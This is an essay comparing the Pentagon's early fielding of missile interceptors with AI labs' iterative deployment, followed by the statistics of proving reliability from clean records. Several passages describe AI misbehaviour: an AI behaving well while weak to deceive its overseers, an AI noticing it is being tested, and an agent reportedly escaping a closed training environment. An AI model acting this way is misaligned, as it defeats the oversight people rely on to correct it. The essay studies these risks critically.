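| Range of conditions | All the targets flew from California and all the interceptors from the Marshall Islands, which kept speeds and distances low |

The five intercepts were a considerable achievement, but they were much stronger evidence that one object could hit another in space than that the system going into the silos would work. By Boehm's standard, the agency was also working in the wrong order, because it left some of its largest risks, the new boosters and the connections between the parts, until close to the deadline.

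Agency officials told GAO that they could not meet the President's date any other way, and that they would return to their usual plan for the next block. But GAO warned that because the missile threat was growing, the agency could always believe it was in an emergency. GAO also doubted that skipping steps saved time, since parts that fail late have to be redesigned.

Rumsfeld's argument depends on three claims: some defence is better than none, developers can learn things at real sites that they cannot learn on test ranges, and they can correct early mistakes in later blocks.

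### Some defence or none

The United States had no other defence against long-range missiles, so if one were launched at it, even an interceptor with a poor chance of hitting it would be better than none. Rumsfeld also had some grounds for urgency, because in 1998 a commission named after him had concluded that the country was underestimating the missile threat.

But in 2002 no missile was on its way, and the practical choice was whether to field the system in 2004 or somewhat later, after more tests. The value of the extra protection from fielding it early depended on how likely an attack was in those years and how well the untested system would have worked, and the Pentagon had little evidence about the second.

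A weak defence can also do harm if leaders trust it too much. In March 2003 an official told senators that the system would have a 90 percent chance of shooting down a North Korean missile the following year, Arms Control Today reported. If each interceptor hits five times in eight, as in the tests, and misses are independent, two interceptors would stop a missile about 86 percent of the time (1 − (3/8)²) and three about 95 percent. Reaching 90 percent would therefore take three of the four interceptors the Pentagon planned to start with. These estimates are optimistic, because interceptors of the same design may all miss for the same reason. A president who believed the official's figure might take risks in a crisis that the real system could not support.

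Other countries might respond as well. US intelligence analysts had reported in 2000 that China, which had about 20 long-range missiles, might expand its nuclear forces faster if the United States deployed a defence. The United States could then face more missiles with some defence than with none. Rumsfeld's comparison left out several such drawbacks, though he may still have been right.

### Learning from an interceptor that nobody fires

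Operating interceptors at a working base provides lessons that test ranges don't. Crews keep watch through an Alaskan winter, parts age, and communication links have to work every day. Most of these lessons concern reliability and maintenance. They provide much less evidence about whether the kill vehicle can find and hit a warhead, because an interceptor that passed every inspection during ten years in its silo could still miss.

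Atlas F crews had been able to load and drain their missiles, though silos were destroyed in the process, but that exercise did not show whether a warhead would reach its target. Finding out whether an interceptor works requires launching it at a target. The Pentagon's original plan, as of December 2002, was to launch test interceptors from Kodiak Island and none from Fort Greely, the main Alaskan base.

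Later tests did use a fielded site. In March 2019 two interceptors launched from Vandenberg in California, where four of the operational interceptors are based, and hit an intercontinental-range target launched from Kwajalein in the Pacific, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Sees MDA Improvements But Still Wary Of NGI*. The U.S. Army's *100th Missile Defense Brigade integral to MDA flight test* describes another successful launch there in December 2023, carried out by soldiers from the brigade that would fire the system in a real attack. These tests count in Rumsfeld's favour, since the agency was learning with real crews at an operational base. But they were planned tests, and the agency could have run them without first declaring the system ready for war.

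Unlike the ground-based interceptors, shorter-range missile defences are used against real attacks. They operated throughout the 12-day war between Iran and Israel in 2025. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the annual assessment for that fiscal year, reports that the agency's analysis of real events was "highly valuable" and helped it to judge performance, improve software and tactics, and decide what to add to its tests. Learning from use works for weapons that are used often. The ground-based interceptors would be used only against a long-range missile attack on the United States, and their purpose is to make such an attack less likely.

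The evidence on whether the interceptors can hit a warhead has therefore come from a small number of tests. The system missed in January 2010 and again that December, when the agency repeated the same test, as Malenic reported in *Defense Daily*. It first hit an intercontinental-class target in May 2017, more than 12 years after the first interceptors went on alert, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*.

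The official success rate is much higher, but it covers four systems combined. In December 2021 the Missile Defense Agency counted 92 successes in 112 intercept attempts since 2001, or 82 percent. That total includes Patriot and two other systems that mostly defend against shorter-range missiles, so it doesn't show how reliable the ground-based system is.

DOT&E now judges that the ground-based system has shown it can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, provided all its sensors are working. That is roughly the modest capability Rumsfeld promised, but the evidence for that judgement comes from the kind of tests his critics wanted before the system was fielded.

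### Correcting mistakes in later blocks

Blocks work well if a programme can quickly and cheaply replace what it has fielded. Boehm developed his model from software projects, though he thought it could also serve systems that include hardware. Programmers can send a corrected version to every user, much as the F-35 programme tries to do with its successive software updates. An interceptor in a silo is harder to change, because engineers have to design, build and test a new kill vehicle and fit it to a rocket.

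The interceptors' record shows how slow this can be. The agency's first deployed kill vehicle hit its target in only two of four tests, the latest of them in 2008. In 2019 it was still on 20 of the 44 interceptors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Damning new report chronicles missile defense slip-ups*. Defense Daily's *GAO Finds DoD Report Offers Limited Insight Into GMD Testing Options* reports that in 2014 the Pentagon was still planning how to show in flight that it had corrected the fault behind the December 2010 failure.

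The agency tried to build a better kill vehicle. Its managers and contractors did not deal adequately with technical risks despite repeated warnings, and the cost more than tripled before the Pentagon cancelled the project, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Finds MDA Had Numerous Warnings About RKV Issues, Costs Tripled*. A completely new interceptor is now in development, but trouble with its rocket motor delayed it by 18 months (Novelly 2026, *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*). CSIS gives 2029 as the target for the interceptor's first flight demonstration, 25 years after the first interceptors were installed.

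The agency did make some corrections, adding better software, a more capable version of the kill vehicle and a powerful new radar in Alaska. Fielding early may not have caused the delays, since a programme that tested first could have made the same mistakes with the new kill vehicle. But under such a programme, the country would not have been relying on the old kill vehicle while it waited for the new one. The promise of a later block justifies fielding a weak early one only if the later block is likely to come soon, and in 2002 the Pentagon had no good evidence that it would.

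### How to test a system bought in stages

The National Research Council accepted that testing would have to change, because a full operational test of every increment would take too long and cost too much. Complex weapons also now face too many possible conditions for any single test to cover. The council recommended full operational tests for stages that bring major upgrades or important new capabilities. For smaller stages, testers could combine trials of individual parts, developmental tests under more realistic conditions, and data from earlier versions already in the field.

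This allows much less than Rumsfeld's plan did. The first missile interceptors were an entirely new capability, so they would have needed a full operational test. Field data would help with later stages, when testers could judge a replacement against the fielded version.

The council wanted testers to look for failures deliberately and early, while a redesign was still cheap. It wanted them to test equipment in conditions where it could barely succeed, which are harsher than those of ordinary tests. Results from such conditions also make it safer to estimate performance in easier ones. Past developmental tests had probably been too gentle, since equipment typically ran only a quarter to a half as long before its first failure in operational tests as it had in developmental tests.

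The National Research Council attributed this to incentives. A programme that fails a test early may lose funding, while one that appears to have no problems keeps it, so managers prefer tests that a system is likely to pass. Evolutionary acquisition gives them more freedom, and so more chances to avoid bad news. The council recommended that independent officials confirm that a technology is mature before it is included in a stage, and that contractors share their test data with the government. It also recommended that the Pentagon archive test and field results for later testers to learn from.

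As an example of testing a weapon that can't be fired often, the council cited the Peacekeeper, a nuclear missile that the Air Force tested in the early 1980s. The Air Force could afford only about 20 operational test flights, far too few to cover every trajectory. It fitted the missiles with extra instruments to learn as much as possible from each flight, and used the results to check a computer model of the missile. It then used the model to make estimates for conditions that no flight had covered.

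The ground-based interceptors need the same approach, but after two decades in service they still lack some of what it requires. DOT&E reports that the agency has had more of its models independently checked, but that significant gaps remain. New enemy missiles also appear faster than the agency can build targets and models to represent them. Models must also be checked against flight tests, and in December 2024 DOT&E rejected the agency's test plan because the plan did not provide enough resources for future ones.

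## The AI labs' case for iterative deployment, premise by premise

The Missile Defense Agency has had few chances to see its interceptors in use, whereas people use AI companies' models all day. The case for iterative deployment depends on how much a company can learn from that use.

### From GPT-2 to a general principle

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs, and held back the full version for fear of misuse. MIT Technology Review (2019) reported that some researchers thought this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. In May OpenAI began releasing larger versions in steps. A version about half the size of the full model came out in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), followed in November.

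OpenAI used the pauses to gather evidence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from different versions of GPT-2. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gives the scores out of 10 as 6.07 for a version with 355 million parameters, 6.72 for one with 774 million, and 6.91 for the full model. The small difference between the last two scores made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the model, though it admitted it could not know of every threat.

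OpenAI staged GPT-2's release by model size rather than by group of users, since anyone could download each published version. It could withhold the next size, but it could not take back one it had already published. It also did not fully control the pace. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that by August 2019 the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the model on its own computers and began with a small private test. Customers' programs sent requests through an interface called an API, so the company could watch how people used the model, limit the number of requests and cut off abusers. In OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), Miles Brundage and seven colleagues wrote that deployment had taught them far more about safety and misuse "than would have been possible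 through research alone".

By 2025 OpenAI had made this a general principle. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task about as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden jump. Under that assumption, it made sense to treat existing systems "with outsized caution relative to their apparent power", with GPT-2 as OpenAI's example. OpenAI now expected a series of increasingly useful systems, and wrote that in this case "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

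Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thought this misdescribed GPT-2. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that nobody had based the caution on an expected leap to AGI. He called the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each one. He was more worried about the burden of proof, because he read the new text as requiring overwhelming evidence of imminent danger from anyone with a concern. Without that evidence, he thought, the company would "just keep shipping".

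OpenAI's record mostly supports Brundage. In November 2019, OpenAI described the release as "a test case of a full staged release process" and hoped that developers of later, more powerful models would find it useful. Brundage may overstate the consistency, since OpenAI changed its approach three months after the announcement. OpenAI also seems to have softened the 2025 text after publishing it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a version in which the caution was "disproportionate" and OpenAI "didn't release the model". The company's page now reads "initially didn't".

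The dispute affects future releases, because the next lab should wait less if GPT-2's harmlessness shows that OpenAI's caution was wasted. But OpenAI did not know in February 2019 that the model was harmless. It found out by releasing small versions while it could still stop, and a lab that draws this lesson would also release in stages.

### The argument in five premises

OpenAI does not set out its case as a formal argument, but it depends on five claims:

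1. Tests before release cannot foresee everything.
2. Ability grows in small steps.
3. The harms of each release are visible, bounded and correctable.
4. Lessons from one model carry over to the next.
5. Society adapts better if it meets the technology gradually.

Someone could reject the claim about society, which concerns a separate benefit, and still think that release makes the next model safer. That conclusion depends on all four of the other claims. A lab that learns a lot from use gains little if the next model is too different for the lessons to apply, or if the harm is too great to repair.

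### Tests cannot foresee everything

Before customers used GPT-3, OpenAI worried mainly about political disinformation and, with a related model, malicious software. It later stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, many of them in other ways, such as generating spam for dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had not thought of some of these misuses and had underestimated how common others would be.

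As a precaution, OpenAI had limited the length of the text GPT-3 could produce, because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. A pilot study found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules, and the company came to suspect that short posts were the greater danger. Standard academic tests did not help much either, because some covered a single narrow topic, such as gender bias about occupations, and some used multiple-choice questions, although customers were asking the model to write.

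OpenAI drew the general conclusion in April 2023, when it wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" (quoted in *OpenAI our approach to AI safety*). This was not an excuse for skipping tests, since OpenAI had just spent more than six months testing and refining GPT-4 before release (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

Critics seldom deny that tests are incomplete, but they object to what OpenAI infers from this. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science, told Nolan that the 2025 statement was "an excuse to dump stuff in the real world" without first confining it and checking that it was safe. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, thought it strange for OpenAI to rely less on theory when it could use every tool it had. OpenAI answers that it assesses models before and after release and will not assume it can predict every problem from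 theory.

That answers the charge of skipping tests, but it leaves open how many people need to be exposed. OpenAI learned from a pilot with a small number of customers that its length limits were useless, but spammers may not turn up until a product is open to nearly everyone. So the premise is true and justifies letting some real users try a model, but a lab needs a further reason to go from a thousand users to a hundred million. Nolan points out that the 2025 statement does not mention staged deployment, in which a lab studies the results from a small group before it admits a larger one.

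### Ability grows in small steps

If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, its dangers should be only slightly worse, and people will encounter a mild form of each danger before a severe one. OpenAI calls the steady growth of AI's usefulness over the years "an advantage for safety".

Google DeepMind makes a similar assumption but words it more carefully. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), it assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability will not jump sharply relative to the computing power and research effort that go into it. This assumption does not limit how fast ability can grow over time. The company also allows that AI may speed up AI research, in which case research effort could grow very fast. Models could then improve startlingly from one year to the next, even if progress were smooth by Google DeepMind's definition.

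Learning from use takes calendar time, so the speed of progress matters as much as its smoothness. If a lab releases a model every four months and progress becomes twice as fast, each model will differ twice as much from its predecessor. To keep the changes the same size, the lab would have to release every two months, which would leave it half as long to learn from each model. Trager told Nolan that iteration works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, and that he was not convinced OpenAI's systems would differ so little.

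Progress has become faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index, which combines many tests of ability, grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years as in the two before, with the change in April 2024. Anthropic told investors in 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. That threshold is twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged that Anthropic had already passed the threshold.

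The most striking figures come from OpenAI. In November 2026 it published the log-perplexity of its models, which measures how badly they predict text. A model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probability *p*ᵢ to the token that really came next, then over *N* tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ).

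Lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's tests of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5. The analysis was done for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had measured each model's loss on the same unpublished sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token used to rise by about 2 percent a year and now rises by about 17 percent.

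It is less clear what this shows about ability. Log-perplexity measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which it learns to solve problems and follow instructions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more useful. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the bend might be an artefact of the measurement, though he doubts it. METR researchers added in December that two broader indices of ability show no such bend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

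The forum post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) explains the bend as mostly catching up, not a sign of endless acceleration. According to the post, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That may well be right, but it gives little reassurance that releases will come in small steps. If two years of improvements arrive together, the new model differs greatly from its predecessor, and users meet the whole difference at once.

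Small steps in ability can also produce large steps in danger. A chemistry student who can do nine steps of a ten-step synthesis can't make the chemical until they learn the tenth. Mowshowitz argues that some models open up new uses, and that precautions suited to the previous model then stop working or no longer match the threat. He suggests GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, the first of OpenAI's models to reason at length before answering, as plausible cases. OpenAI can fairly reply that none of these models caused a disaster, but they all came before the present speed-up and were weak enough that a fairly large step was still safe.

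### Harms are visible, bounded and correctable

This premise has held for most faults so far. A company that runs a model on its own computers can see suspicious requests, cut off a customer or restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did after updating GPT-4o in 2025. The worst harm from spammers using GPT-3 was limited, and OpenAI had time to respond.

Even this record has gaps. In 2022 OpenAI asked what kinds of safety incident it might still be missing, and admitted it had been slow to deal with some misuse it had no clear policy on. A company also can no longer correct a model once it has published the weights (the files that contain the model's parameters), as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

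In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, considers what happens when the premise fails. He accepts that people in most technical fields try a design, see what goes wrong and repeat until it works. If that also works for AI, he reasons, humanity probably survives. He concludes that AI would kill people on a large scale mostly in cases where this loop breaks down, so safety researchers should concentrate on those cases.

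Wentworth gives two well-known ways the loop can fail. One is a sudden jump in ability, after which the first system would have to be right on the first attempt. The other is an AI that behaves well to deceive the people watching it, so that nobody sees a problem to fix. Iteration could even make concealment worse. Suppose a model has a hundred faults, of which its developers can observe ninety, and they retrain it until they see none. The record is then clean, but the model still has the ten faults they cannot see.

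Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputes that every harm is bounded. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he argues that people must align AI, meaning give it aims compatible with human survival, on the "first critical try", because a sufficiently capable system with the wrong aims could kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake. Before that point, people can learn only from systems too weak to kill everyone.

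His argument applies even if ability grows smoothly, because some model will still be the first one able to overpower its operators, and its behaviour may change at that point. An AI with bad aims gains nothing by rebelling while people can easily shut it down. If it understands this, it will cooperate for as long as it is weak, and its years of good behaviour will look the same as a safe system's.

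Readers of Yudkowsky sometimes confuse two claims. The first is that people get only one attempt at the dangerous level, which is close to true by definition if failure means extinction. The second, that nothing they learn beforehand will help much, is far more doubtful. Missile engineers learned how to protect a returning warhead by using small models and gas guns, though these tests never fully matched a real re-entry. Their problem was easier in one respect, because a warhead cannot detect that it is being tested, whereas an AI might.

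*Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022), a direct reply to Wentworth, defends iteration more generally by arguing that people have a poor record of solving hard problems by reasoning alone. Small errors enter at each step, and after a long enough chain without any check against reality, the conclusion is worth almost nothing. On this view, it is better to change the conditions so that iteration becomes possible. A later essay, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, considers whether developers could start from a fairly powerful AI that accepts correction in familiar settings and work carefully towards one that always does. Its author thinks that trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail.

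These replies support experimenting with models more than releasing them. If one mistake could be fatal, Leveson's rule for trial and error applies fully, and a lab should iterate on a confined model. But even confinement can fail. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an AI agent escaped from a closed environment that OpenAI was using for training, and that the company paused the training and testing of its most capable models.

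In its 2025 statement, OpenAI acknowledged that harms might not stay bounded. It said that AI's failures could extend to an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" and that the risks of some future model might outweigh its benefits. In that case, it would probably test the model in secure settings, offer it only to trusted users, or release what the model produced but not the model itself.

But OpenAI would have to recognise such a model before releasing it, and it could do so only through tests, which the case for iterative deployment treats as incomplete. A lab that trusts its tests less has more reason to learn from use, but less reason to think its next release is safe enough to learn from. It can avoid this conflict only if its tests are much better at detecting catastrophic dangers than ordinary ones. That is possible, since a lab can concentrate on a short list of severe risks, but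 it has to show that its tests are in fact that much better.

### Lessons carry over to the next model

OpenAI can point to two improvements that came from GPT-3 and outlasted it. It built programs to detect the sexual, hateful or violent text that GPT-3 produced, then used them to remove similar text from the training data of later models. It also trained a version of GPT-3, called InstructGPT, to follow users' intentions. That work began as research on long-term alignment, and customers strongly preferred the resulting model.

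Some lessons from the same history did not transfer, even though each model in that period was largely a bigger version of the last. OpenAI and its partners spent much of 2019 studying whether people would use GPT-2 for propaganda. When GPT-3 reached customers a year later, much of the misuse was of other kinds, and the limits on length, which were designed against propaganda, did almost nothing.

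OpenAI concedes in its 2025 statement that what it learns from earlier models or other training methods is "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In the statement's own example, OpenAI was introducing models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and it wanted to learn from real use how to make them safe. It would not have needed to do so if the lessons of earlier models had been enough.

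Some lessons are probably more likely than others to remain useful for later models. What a company learns about people, such as how spammers disguise their accounts, should stay useful as long as the people stay the same. Most of what it learns about running a service should also carry over, including how to review flagged requests, whom to call at night, and how quickly it can withdraw a version. Lessons about a model's behaviour are less durable, since the next round of training may change that behaviour. The F-35's testers found the same problem on a smaller scale when new software disrupted functions that had worked before.

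Mowshowitz thinks the lessons are most likely to fail when they matter most. A model capable enough to get round an old safeguard can also do more harm once it has, so the safeguard may well fail just as the potential harm grows. OpenAI's reply is to look for "methods that scale", meaning safety methods that work better as models become more capable. It had already used AI to write critiques that helped people notice flaws in other AI output. But the company said the larger hope, that greater intelligence can help to align superintelligence, was not yet proven.

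The concession weakens the premise without refuting it. Engineers in every field use lessons that are not definitive, but for each new design they check whether the conditions behind the old lesson still apply. A lab that relies on its record with the last model should therefore explain what has changed since, and the explanation needs to be longer when progress is faster.

### Society adapts better to gradual exposure

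OpenAI also wants to give people time to adjust. A teacher who has seen a weak model write a passable essay can change the homework before a stronger model writes an excellent one. Legislators, employers and security engineers can make similar changes in their own fields, and they can tell the labs what is going wrong.

The release of GPT-2 gives some support to this. It gave outside researchers a model to study, and OpenAI published a program that could recognise the full model's writing about 95 percent of the time. OpenAI thought the program was too inaccurate to use alone and acknowledged that publishing it would also help people evade detection. Criminals can adapt too, because they get the same gradual introduction as everyone else.

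The main problem is that release changes how fast the technology develops. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz argues that ChatGPT's most important effect was to act as a starting gun. It set off a rush of interest and spending, brought OpenAI capital and turned it into a product company. If he is right, each gradual release brings the next one closer, so society gets more warning but has less time to prepare. OpenAI's 2018 charter expressed a similar concern, that the late stages of AGI development might become a race that left no time for precautions.

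OpenAI could answer that others would have built such models anyway. The groups that replicated GPT-2 within six months support this claim, and keeping one lab's model secret does not prepare anyone for a rival's. The argument is stronger when several labs are about to reach an ability than when a single lab has reached it first.

Nobody has measured whether gradual exposure has helped, and doing so would be hard because no comparable society met these models all at once. In 2022 OpenAI knew of individual copywriters who had become much more productive, and of some jobs lost and others created, but wrote that it lacked a good understanding of the net effect. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told Nolan that iterative deployment amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public".

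### How labs limit exposure

The labs agree more about the premises than about what to restrict when a premise looks doubtful. OpenAI held back larger versions of GPT-2 and limited the number of customers for GPT-3. Anthropic now restricts one form of a model to some customers. In November 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, according to its announcement. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

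| Release | What the lab held back | Can the lab withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Larger versions, until researchers had studied smaller ones | No, because people keep the files they downloaded |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Access for most customers, until a private test was over | Yes |
| Fable and Mythos 5.2 (2026) | The form with fewer safeguards, except from approved organisations | Yes |

Anthropic's split between public models and Mythos, which only vetted organisations can use, responds to a weakness in the claim that harms are correctable. A company can fix a model after it writes a million clumsy emails, but it cannot undo an epidemic. Restricting access lets Anthropic learn how experts use the dangerous abilities without offering them to everyone, and lets a hospital laboratory get an answer that a public model would refuse.

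However, this protection depends on the safeguards. Fable is the same model, so any member of the public who found a way around them could use its dangerous abilities. In the spring of 2019, by contrast, people who wanted the larger version of GPT-2 had to build their own. Mowshowitz thinks a company can responsibly be much more aggressive with closed releases than with open ones, because it has better options if something goes wrong.

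### The 2026 proposal for agreed limits

Mowshowitz accepted iterative deployment for the models of early 2025, but said it works only if a lab also uses it to work out when to stop. For most of its history, OpenAI's public case for iterative deployment had no general rule for when to stop, but the company proposed one in November 2026.

When Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the log-perplexity figures, he suggested that labs adopt common limits based on that score and other measurements. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, then argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that labs should agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. They wrote that labs could loosen the limits as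 safety methods improve and people become more capable, but that a lab should have to demonstrate that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold.

This changes the argument for iterative deployment in two ways. In 2025 OpenAI treated small steps as a fact about how AI develops, and now it proposes that labs impose them. The new rule also puts the burden of proof on the lab that wants to go ahead, which Brundage had found missing. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious labs do not fall behind, and they reported that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

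Perplexity is convenient because a lab can measure it before the model is trained further or used by anyone. Altman and Brockman call it their "closest approximation of model IQ". Within days, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that the score misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push labs to put more into reinforcement learning, which the score does not count. Mowshowitz adds that labs divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare.

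Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much progress could continue under such a limit. He compared reasoning models with public weights and the same perplexity over time, and found that their ability rose 52 percent as fast as that of the best open models, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading labs' models behave the same way, which he thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. That would give labs about twice as long to learn from each model, but it would not stop them from reaching a dangerous one.

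The proposal also lacks the details that would make it binding. As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, commented on the post in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) and read the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too dismissive of a company that has just published figures its competitors can use. But the first limit is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, and for now each lab would decide that for itself.

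## How much safety a record of use can prove

Altman and Brockman want a lab to demonstrate that its safeguards are sufficient before it passes each limit. Labs already have extensive evidence of one kind, since millions of people used the last model and no disaster followed. Engineers who work on aircraft controls, nuclear plants and driverless cars have spent decades working out how much such a record can prove. They have found that it is good evidence that failures are uncommon, but not that they are extremely rare.

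### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same unknown probability *p* of failing each time someone uses it, and one use has no effect on the next. The probability of *n* uses without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. Statisticians commonly draw the line at a 5 percent chance, so the largest *p* that the record leaves open is the solution of

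(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons, who might take a report of no complications to mean that an operation has no risk. Even if 300 patients have no complications, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 100. The shortcut works for more than 30 uses. For fewer, the original equation still holds. By that equation, twenty successes in a row, about as many test flights as the Air Force could afford for the Peacekeeper missile, would show only that the failure rate is below 14 percent.

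It takes about three million uses without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in a million uses. If an AI service has 700 million users who each send one message a week, it receives three million messages in about 43 minutes. But at that scale, a one-in-a-million failure would still occur hundreds of times a week.

As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, "95 percent confidence" in such a bound means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a record this clean would turn up at most 5 percent of the time. People often misread it as a 95 percent chance that the system is that safe. To calculate that chance, an analyst has to use Bayesian statistics, which start from what someone believed before the test and revise it using the results.

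Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, did this for an observer who starts with no idea how reliable a program is. After the program has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time *t* is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 clean hours, then, there is an even chance of another 1,000 and only one chance in ten of another 9,000.

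### Failure rates too low to measure

Civil aviation has a much stricter standard, usually requiring less than one catastrophic failure of a critical aircraft system in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

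In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check a similar requirement by testing. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers with one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for one failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but they can rarely afford more than ten. One failure would also be too few for a reliable estimate.

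Prior knowledge can make up for some of the missing testing, but nearly all the confidence then has to come from that knowledge. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers want to show that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours, but they can test it for only a thousand. The test can support that conclusion only if they essentially believed it beforehand.

One solution is to require less reliability from the software. British guidance for nuclear plants told assessors never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record. A plant that needs more protection must get it from separate safety systems. Civil aviation regulators kept their billion-hour requirement but did not require statistical proof that software meets it. Instead, they check that developers followed good practice. Littlewood and Strigini think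 this falls far short of the assurance needed.

### Improving a system by letting it fail

These calculations treat the system as fixed, whereas engineers usually repair what breaks. Reliability growth models try to give credit for the repairs. In 1964 J. T. Duane noticed a pattern in the testing of aircraft equipment: on a graph with logarithmic scales, the total number of failures rose in a straight line as testing went on. Analysts working for the US Army developed this into the Crow-AMSAA model, now the Pentagon's standard, as the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) recounts. The expected number of failures after *t* hours is

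*N*(*t*) = λ*t*^β.

The number λ sets the scale, and β describes the trend. If β is 1, failures arrive at a steady rate, and if it is below 1, they become less frequent because the repairs are working. The slope of the curve, λβ*t*^(β−1), is the current failure rate, and one divided by that rate is the mean time between failures.

With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the expected number of failures is the square root of *t*, and the mean time between failures is twice the square root of *t*:

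| Total hours of use | Failures so far | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 20 hours |
| 10,000 | 100 | 200 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 hours |

Each tenfold improvement takes ten times as many failures and a hundred times as much use. Users of an office program can tolerate a hundred crashes, each of which loses someone an afternoon's work. The Atlas F fleet had only 71 missiles, too few for a hundred explosions.

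The number of failures an improvement takes depends heavily on β. A tenfold improvement multiplies the number of failures by less than three when β is 0.3, but by more than 200 when it is 0.7. The example's value of 0.5 is close to at least one real case. Littlewood and Strigini give test data for a command-and-control system whose estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 units after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th. That 3.6-fold improvement took almost 12 times as much total running time. A power law drawn through those two failure counts has a β of about 0.48.

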